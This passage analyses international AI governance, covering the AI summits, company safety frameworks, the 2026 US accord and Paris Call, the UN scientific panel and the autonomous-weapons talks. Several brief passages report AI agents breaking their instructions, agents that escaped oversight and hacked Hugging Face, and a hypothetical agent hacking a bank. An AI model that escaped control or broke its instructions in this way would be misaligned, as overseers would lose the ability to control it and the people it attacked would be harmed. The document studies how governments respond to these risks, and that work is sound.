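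The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels arrived at a much lower figure, estimating that governments delivered roughly a third of the economic promises G7 leaders made between 1975 and 1989. They compared promises with results such as growth and inflation, which governments only partly control. The two methods err in opposite directions, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates. The Toronto scores are more useful for comparing members or subjects than for judging how much summits achieve.

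### The AI summits

Four summits on AI took place between 2023 and 2026. The table gives the main declaration from each.

| Summit | Signatories | Notable absences | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 29, including the United States, China and the EU | None among the leading AI powers | An international scientific report on AI safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 11, including the EU | China | Safety commitments by companies; a network of government testing institutes |
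| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China | United States, United Kingdom | Projects on public-interest AI, energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90, including the United States and China | None among the leading AI powers | Voluntary projects on access to AI and its uses |

The scientific report is the clearest success of the summit series. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, about 30 countries nominated experts to advise on it, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. It therefore passes the first check of the influence test. Britain's AI Safety Institute is weaker evidence that the summits were valuable, because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it a week before Bletchley and it grew out of an existing government team.

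Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security. The United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment.

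The Paris summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025) dealt mainly with access, jobs, energy and public-interest projects. The columnist Parmy Olson called the declaration vague and found almost nothing in it on safety. She reported that President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. She also noted that the Bletchley meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit" and the Paris one the "AI Action Summit". India called its meeting the "AI Impact Summit".

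António Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, described the New Delhi meeting as the first AI summit in the global South. It brought in many governments that earlier meetings had largely ignored. But more signatories do not indicate a stronger agreement. The two declarations with the most signatures required little on safety, and the company commitments from Seoul, the most specific promises in the series, did not need many governments to sign.

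### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included American, European, Chinese, South Korean and Emirati firms. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would test its most capable models and respond to danger, and set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

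This design resembles that of the nuclear summits. The companies signed by name and promised to publish a document by the next meeting, so anyone could check whether they had done it. Twelve of the 20 eventually published a framework, and the other eight faced no penalty. Several of the twelve published in the weeks before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline worked.

The most detailed scoring of the 12 frameworks is in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit. It uses 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. Most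 frameworks did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or define a capability level at which the company would pause development.

The study assessed companies' written plans against criteria stricter than the Seoul text, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company kept 35% of its promises. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or run careful tests and describe them badly. Several companies have revised their frameworks since the study. The finding about pausing is still serious, because the promise not to develop a dangerous model means little unless the company has said what would trigger it.

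The Seoul commitments did not appoint anyone to judge whether companies were keeping them, as a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

### The US accord of September 2026

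On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
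2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reported.

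An external auditor is an improvement on Seoul, which had no equivalent. But a company chooses its own auditor, and if the results stay private, outsiders cannot tell a strict audit from a lenient one. Outsiders had a similar problem judging companies' earlier pledges to the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on those pledges, using only what they had disclosed. The average score was just over 50%, and the average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not check.

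AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, argues that the accord committed its signatories only to what they all already did, and to less than some of them had publicly demanded that month. If that is right, the accord fails the third check of the influence test. The newsletter also suggests that the six companies were writing future rules in a form that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. This is possible, but the accord has only 308 words and does not define an adequate audit, so most of the cost of any later law is still undecided. The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over a series of incidents involving AI agents. The commission can compel them to hand over documents and testify, which nobody can do under the accord.

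### The Paris Call

Macron convened governments and AI companies again on 9 November 2026, mostly by video, to follow up talks at the G7 summit in June. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its first signatories were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part, but none of the three governments was among the first signatories.

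The promises are more detailed than those in the American accord. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that signatories will build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in one public repository. Developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, and build ways to shut those systems down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

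The text has no sanctions or binding deadlines, and it creates no authority that could order a developer to stop a model. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global para la regulación* also describes an unresolved dispute between researchers, who want to examine models in depth, and companies, which argue that too much openness would expose weaknesses and sensitive data. Until that dispute is settled, developers decide how much independent evaluators may see.

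Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he agreed with the declaration's content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. "Never" is too strong, since governments kept most of their nuclear pledges, which were not enforceable either. But those governments had a fixed date to report back to each other, and they were not competing in a way that rewarded poor uranium security. AI developers do compete, and a rigorous test can delay a release.

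HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported 17 states and 10 developers as signatories shortly before the Bridgetown summit, and Macron told the summit on 23 November that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed at the launch, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

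Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to sell in a market, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. This would make the missing companies join if they wanted to sell there, and it would need legislation in each market. The legislation would also have to be more precise than the Call, because a court could not easily decide whether a company had accepted "responsibility" according to its role.

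### Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The organisers had ruled out a negotiated outcome in advance and kept military uses off the agenda. At the close, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He also described the summit's call as an appeal to "begin discussions" on such a framework, so the deadline looks more like his own target than one governments have accepted.

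Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, described the framework as a structure that countries could use to build their own systems for assessing and handling AI risks. It would not be a treaty or a regulation. Many countries need such a structure. High-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to figures he cited. Guterres wants national approaches to be compatible, with comparable tests, shared terms and reports of serious incidents.

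The hosts also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in the global South's capacity to use and test AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres has proposed a fund with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no donors named in the text and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will face a deadline that no government has promised to meet. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reported that Guterres would urge his successor to give AI particular attention.

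Smaller governments made concrete demands at the meeting. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country, and that buyers should be able to switch off what they have bought. A small state could write the second demand into its own procurement contracts without waiting for a global framework, provided suppliers still wanted its business. Suppliers might be more likely to accept the clause if several small states insisted on it.

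### Signs of an empty pledge

Four omissions make a pledge easy to break without anyone noticing:

- **No named actor.** "Participants will work to" do something gives no single government or company the job.
- **No date.** A promise without a deadline is never late.
- **No measure.** Words such as "strengthen" and "promote" do not describe a result that an outsider could look for.
- **No reviewer.** If only the promiser judges whether it has kept the promise, the verdict is predictable.

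| Pledge or request | Actor | Date | Measure | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's nuclear pledge, 2010 | Ukraine | 2012 | No highly enriched uranium left in the country | The other governments at the next summit |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | February 2025 for the framework | A published framework with thresholds | None |
| US accord, 2026 | Six companies | None | Four layers of control, loosely described | An auditor that the company chooses and that need not publish |
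| Paris Call, 2026 | Signatories, according to role | None | Partly: published test results, shutdown mechanisms | None |
| Bridgetown request, 2026 | All UN member states | November 2027 | A framework with undefined content | Independent oversight, not yet designed |

A pledge can have all four elements and still change nothing if the signatory has already done what it promises. A negotiator should therefore also ask for the baseline. In the Paris Call, for example, developers promise to let qualified experts evaluate their systems. A stronger version would require each developer to state how many of its models outside experts tested in 2026, and to give a named institute access to every new frontier model at least 30 days before release. The institute would publish a summary of each test and a list of developers that had refused access. The signatories could agree now to publish the first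 list at the next AI summit, which Switzerland is due to host in Geneva in 2027.

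## Setting up a standing body through the General Assembly

A series of summits ends when no government offers to host the next one. The General Assembly can keep work on a subject going for longer by setting up a body with a continuing mandate, funding and a date for its next report. UN staff then have to organise the next meeting even if ministers have lost interest.

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess existing research. The dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners.

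### The drafting choices

Drafters have to choose between a body of governments and a body of experts. If every government has a seat, none can complain of being excluded, but the talks are slow. A small expert group works faster, but governments find its conclusions easier to ignore. The Assembly made the panel an expert body and spread its seats widely.

| Choice | What the Assembly decided for the AI panel |
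|---|---|
| Selection | The Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes 40 names; the Assembly appoints them for three years |
| Balance | No more than two members of one nationality or employer; one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country |
| Independence | Members serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest |
| Scope | Non-military AI only |
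| Reporting | One report a year, plus briefs on particular subjects when the panel wants them |
| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts, which donors must make public |
| Duration | The Assembly may reconsider both bodies in the session that opens in September 2027 |

The rule on independence excludes UN employees but not company employees, who can serve if they disclose their interests. Governments have no say over the panel's text. At the UN's climate science panel, governments approve the summary of each report line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown. The AI panel works faster and more freely, but governments can more easily dismiss a report they dislike.

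A sponsor can win an Assembly vote without consensus but usually seeks consensus, because a new body needs information and money from governments that might otherwise vote against it. This gives any government willing to force a vote influence over the text. The 2025 resolution passed without a vote, but in February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

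### What the compromise gave up

Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. In September 2024, the Secretary-General's advisers recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and UN members committed to both in the Global Digital Compact. Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on the details, which took most of a year.

The military exclusion grew over successive drafts. In the June 2025 draft, the words "non-military domain" described only the Compact. The next draft limited the resolution itself to non-military AI. The text of 17 July extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do, and the UN General Assembly kept that wording in August.

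One sentence in the preamble therefore limits what the panel's 40 scientists may study. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) left out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. It could still examine misuse by private groups, and found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, though the size of the danger remains poorly understood. A model that helps a terrorist would also help a state's weapons laboratory, so the military exclusion is hard to defend scientifically. The exclusion probably made agreement possible, since governments that guard their military programmes had less to fear from the panel.

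The drafters made other concessions. The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not recommend a law. The Dialogue does not negotiate a text, and its two co-chairs write a summary in their own name. The Assembly provided no new budget. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, paid for the panel's early work, and the panel's secretariat acknowledged that it could not have done the work without them. Depending on four donors is risky for a body meant to be independent, although nobody has shown that they influenced the findings.

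### What the panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The report's main argument is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before they regulate, but by the time they have it, they may be too late to act.

The report cites recent estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel also found that developers have no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that there is growing evidence of AI agents breaking their instructions.

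The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from legislation to company codes of ethics, and found that their users rarely measure whether they work. The panel, which the UN created, nevertheless came close to recommending a UN platform for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists, calling it "one promising option".

Much of the science was already available. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, had chaired the international report that came out of the Bletchley summit. The panel's contribution is its membership. Scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran put their names to the finding about control, though no member had to endorse every point. Their participation makes the finding harder for diplomats to dismiss as Western alarmism.

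The annual reporting cycle is slow for this subject. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. The panel can partly solve this by issuing briefs. Its September 2026 brief on AI agents came two months after OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, which is a respectable delay for a UN body. The brief covered both the escape and the hack, the Center on International Cooperation reported.

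### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, 2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, many more governments took part than at any of the AI summits.

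The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Most other groups put safety first. Governments also differed on human rights. Ayalew and colleagues found that the statements of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention them, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law.

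Ayalew and colleagues see access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, as the one theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, came to a similar view. Their summary, published as UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of "emerging convergence", two of which concern AI's promise for development and the gaps in computing power, data and skills. Governments can easily agree that poorer countries need more computing power while nobody has to pay for it.

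Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that week that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The ITU launched a rival model in the same city, a commission of more than 40 heads of state, UN leaders and executives from firms such as Nvidia, Microsoft and ZTE. The ITU avoided an Assembly negotiation by choosing the members itself, and it left out civil society. Sonia Livingstone, who sits on the scientific panel, signed an open letter objecting to this.

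The resolution passes the first check of the influence test because two bodies exist and have done their work on time. No one has yet shown that a government changed a law or policy because of them. The next opportunity is the second Dialogue, which the United Nations has scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities, a task their predecessors did not have. These understandings will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had called for a more ambitious outcome, a sequenced roadmap with a process for delivering it.

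### Separate resolutions on military AI

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first general resolutions on AI, one proposed by the United States on safe and trustworthy AI and one proposed by China on capacity-building. Both passed without a vote and made few demands.

The General Assembly deals with military AI in other resolutions, which do go to a vote. In December 2024 it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI apart from autonomous weapons. He received 31 submissions from states, compared with 73 in an earlier exercise on autonomous weapons, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Fewer governments had a developed position on the broader subject. The Secretary-General's report recommended a dedicated process, and in December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with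 5 abstentions, to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

In the Assembly, one resolution usually requests views, the next convenes a discussion of them, and a later one may create a body. A sponsor loses momentum if its resolutions stop adding tasks. The Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons led to two days of consultations in New York, which 96 states attended. Its 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6 but only encouraged further exchanges. The United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, voted against the 2025 one.

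### Cyber security: from expert groups to a permanent mechanism

The Assembly went through a longer version of this process with cyber security. In 1998, Russia introduced a resolution asking for governments' views. A group of 15 government experts met in 2004 and 2005, and five more groups followed by 2021. The eleven voluntary norms appeared in a 2015 report, eleven years after the first group began.

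The experts who met in 2016 and 2017 could not agree on a report. In 2018 the Assembly adopted both an American resolution for a sixth expert group and a Russian resolution for a working group open to every state, with much the same mandate. Because no state has a veto in the Assembly, rival sponsors can each win a majority and create separate bodies. Governments had to staff both groups between 2019 and 2021, which is hardest for small delegations. The two groups avoided contradicting each other, and from 2021 a single open group chaired by Singapore continued the work. In July 2025 it recommended a permanent Global Mechanism.

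Its most practical product is a directory of officials whom other governments can contact during a cyber incident. By January 2026, 121 states had named someone, according to Security Council Report. Governments can exchange contact details even when they disagree on most other issues. The norms have a weaker record. Attacks on hospitals, power systems and elections have continued, though no one can know whether there would have been more without the norms. Diplomats working on AI could set up a similar directory in a year or two, but agreeing on norms would probably take longer.

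### From Eisenhower's speech to the atomic energy agency

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being in July 1957.

A standing body alone does not explain this. The Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission on atomic energy. The United States proposed to the commission that all dangerous nuclear activity be put under international control, and it would give up its own bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused, and the commission achieved nothing before the Assembly dissolved it in 1952. Eisenhower brought the same subject to the Assembly but asked for much less, since neither side had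 to disarm.

He also offered to share nuclear technology, which other countries wanted. Congress changed American law in 1954 to allow this, and states without reactors had a reason to join an agency that might supply them. The Soviet Union at first insisted on a ban on nuclear weapons before anything else, but the United States began drafting a statute with seven other governments. The Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea in December 1954. The Soviet Union joined the talks the next year, once it was clear that the agency might open without it. In October 1956, 81 governments approved the statute unanimously.

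The statute was a treaty, so it bound the governments that ratified it. The agency developed differently from what the speech proposed. Few countries obtained fuel through it, because the United States supplied them directly, and its inspectors gained broad access only under later nuclear treaties.

For AI, the equivalent offer would be computing power or access to strong models in return for safety checks. The governments in Geneva would probably welcome it, but most of the computing power is American, and the present US administration opposes global governance of AI. In 1953, by contrast, the United States held the nuclear technology and also proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency.

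### Do expert bodies delay rules?

Critics argue that a standing body lets governments look busy while they avoid rules. The talks on autonomous weapons provide good evidence for this. Bruun and colleagues found that the expert group's mandate, which runs from 2024 to 2026, had made states cautious in other forums because they were waiting for its result. A government that opposes a rule can easily support another year of study.

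The usual reply, that rules need agreed facts, holds for some problems. Governments can't write a threshold for dangerous models until they agree on what to measure, and most can't measure it alone. But the reply doesn't hold for a limit on frontier development, because Washington and Beijing would each still fear falling behind even with a better report.

Governments can agree on rules before the facts are complete. They signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty required regular reviews of its limits against expert assessments, and governments tightened the limits in 1990. The AI panel's findings are not tied to any rule in this way. Guterres told governments not to wait when he launched the panel's report (UN News, 2026), but nobody has to respond to its findings by any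 date. The Assembly could change that when it reviews the panel, by asking each government to report within six months what it has done about the panel's main warnings.

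## Negotiating a binding treaty

Expert groups can study a problem for decades without obliging any government to act. Governments that want binding obligations and can't get them from the Security Council have to negotiate a treaty. A treaty passes through eight stages, and different people can stop it at each one.

### The steps, and who can stop each one

A negotiating mandate instructs diplomats to write a treaty on a given subject, often by a set date. In a forum that works by consensus, any member can block one. The UN General Assembly can grant one over objections, as it did in December 2016 for talks on banning nuclear weapons. The following July, 122 states adopted the resulting treaty. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks or has since joined the treaty.

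The chair of the talks usually writes the draft, and delegations put square brackets around words they don't accept. Under a consensus rule, one delegation can keep its brackets until the last night of the talks, when the chair has to either drop the phrase or end without an agreed text.

Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets a default of two-thirds of the states voting, but a conference may choose another rule, and disarmament talks usually choose consensus. In 1996, India used the consensus rule to block the nuclear test-ban treaty in the Geneva disarmament conference. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

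Each government decides for itself whether to sign, and signing obliges it only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Domestic opponents can then try to block ratification. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators can stop a treaty, because consent needs two-thirds of those voting. The Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

A treaty enters into force once it has the ratifications its text requires. The landmine ban needed ratification by any 40 states. The test-ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, so any one of them can block it. Nine of these ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. India was outvoted when the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty, but its refusal to sign is enough to keep the treaty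 out of force.

Verification depends on access, which a government can deny. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of another party's site, but no party has ever done so.

An amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure that lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds all of them without new ratifications. An AI treaty with numerical thresholds would need a similar procedure.

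Members can also leave a treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were withdrawing from the landmine ban.

### How long it takes

| Treaty | First proposal | Opened for signature | In force | Years from proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958, Ireland at the General Assembly | 1968 | 1970 | 12 |
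| Montreal Protocol | 1983, Nordic proposal to limit ozone-depleting gases | 1987 | 1989 | 6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968, on the agenda of the Geneva disarmament talks | 1993 | 1997 | 29 |
| Landmine ban | 1992, call by a group of charities | 1997 | 1999 | 7 |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | 1954, India's call for a halt to testing | 1996 | Not in force | 72 so far |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. The landmine treaty took 29 months to enter into force if the count starts in October 1996, when Canada invited governments to return and sign a ban.

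The Montreal Protocol was agreed quickly because the main producers supported it. Few companies made the ozone-depleting gases, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, when American firms feared that Congress would otherwise regulate them alone. The protocol banned trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. It could enter into force only once states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had joined. Nearly every country was therefore better off joining than staying out.

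The sponsors of the landmine ban negotiated it quickly because they went ahead without the reluctant powers. They moved the talks out of a forum that required consensus, allowed two-thirds voting at the final conference, and relied on governments to report on their own compliance instead of sending inspectors. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required agreement among the major powers and inspections of private chemical plants. The Soviet Union refused intrusive inspections until 1987, and negotiators finished the text only after the Cold War ended. Negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty stalled over American nuclear weapons in allied countries, but finished less than a year after the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967. A treaty on frontier AI would face the same problem as the Chemical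 Weapons Convention, because it would also require inspections of private firms that hold valuable secrets.

### Autonomous weapons: from 2014 to the 2023 mandate

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. Each new protocol needs consensus, which the parties reached in 1995 to ban blinding lasers before any army had put them into service. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying The Guardian, reported that the forum has made no new law on weapons in 30 years, which is nearly right but omits a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions.

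In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding text on autonomous weapons. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed any new treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty* (2018), and the 88 participating states agreed only to keep talking. France and Germany had suggested a non-binding political declaration as a compromise, but it also failed to win consensus. The following year the parties agreed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

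The same thing happened in December 2021 at the convention's review conference, which is held every five years. Forty countries wanted new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) named Russia, the United States, India and Israel as mainly responsible for preventing it. The conference gave the group of government experts ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider possible "measures".

In 2023 the parties gave the group a new task, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to finish by the end of 2026. The words "without prejudging its nature" meant that a state could help write the text without conceding that it would ever be law. This let Russia and the United States keep taking part in the talks, and it put off the main disagreement for three years.

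### Three years on one text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a single "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each session. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. Its *Rolling text* (2025) included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation could reopen a settled paragraph in the final week.

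Much of the argument was over single words, as Bruun and colleagues describe. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most other states wanted to drop it, because the rules might otherwise not cover systems that wound people or destroy buildings. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, excluding those that just select and engage one. They feared that looser wording would also cover guided missiles. These choices determine which existing weapons a future treaty would cover.

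Agreeing on human control was harder still. By 2025 most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan held that the laws of war already require this control. The United States held that it is a useful way to comply with those laws but not a legal requirement in itself. Under the US view, a state can decide that a given weapon doesn't need it.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes the weapons, confirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and contains restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But the group cut references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability and traceability at the insistence of Russia, the United States and others, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).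 The cut to design and development probably matters most, because developers settle much of how a weapon chooses targets before a commander switches it on.

### The positions before the vote

Diplomats set out their positions a week later, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* has a transcript. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, thought each state should choose its own form of human control, and wanted the experts to continue as a discussion forum. It also said that taking the subject to any other forum would be counterproductive.

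The United States was less categorical. It praised the agreed text and asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, but left open what the result should be called. Turkey had stated on record that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing, and South Africa asked for negotiations but cautioned against moving them out of the convention.

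Support for negotiations had meanwhile grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 parties that supported them, and a year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporting states, 70 of them parties to the convention. In October 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

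These totals count different things. The 42 countries were ready to negotiate "an instrument" and did not say whether it should be binding. They included France and Germany, which Antena 3 lists among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement in November. The two positions are compatible, but counting all 42 as supporters of a treaty overstates the majority for one.

### The review conference of November 2026

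The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed completing negotiations within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count of supporting states halfway through the conference. Russia stalled from the first day, according to diplomats who spoke to The Guardian, while the American delegation looked for a text that everyone could accept. RBC-Ukraine reported that the United States had proposed a five-year timetable. A Human Rights Watch adviser rejected it, saying that states can agree a treaty in 15 months.

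The talks ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses the weaker "elaborate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will elaborate an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. They will then recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, A News reported. Procedural quarrels kept the conference from reviewing how well states follow the existing convention. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president over the exclusion of several non-members from the talks.

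Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to binding rules was still open. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The wording of the experts' mandate has slowly moved from "measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to an instrument. But a state that objects to binding rules can still use the consensus rule in 2028 to block either the text or its legal form. The new mandate gives Russia no reason to give way then.

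### Leaving the forum

Sponsors of a treaty have three other routes. They can go to the General Assembly, where 163 votes are more than enough to open negotiations. They can hold their own conference outside the UN, as the sponsors of the landmine ban did in 1997 and those of the cluster munitions ban did in 2008. They can also use Article 8 of the weapons convention, which Panama has pointed to and which lets a majority of the parties require a conference on a new protocol. A majority is 65, and 70 parties already say they want negotiations. However, the article calls for the "full participation" of the states present, which objectors could read as requiring consensus again, so they might be able to block a protocol there too.

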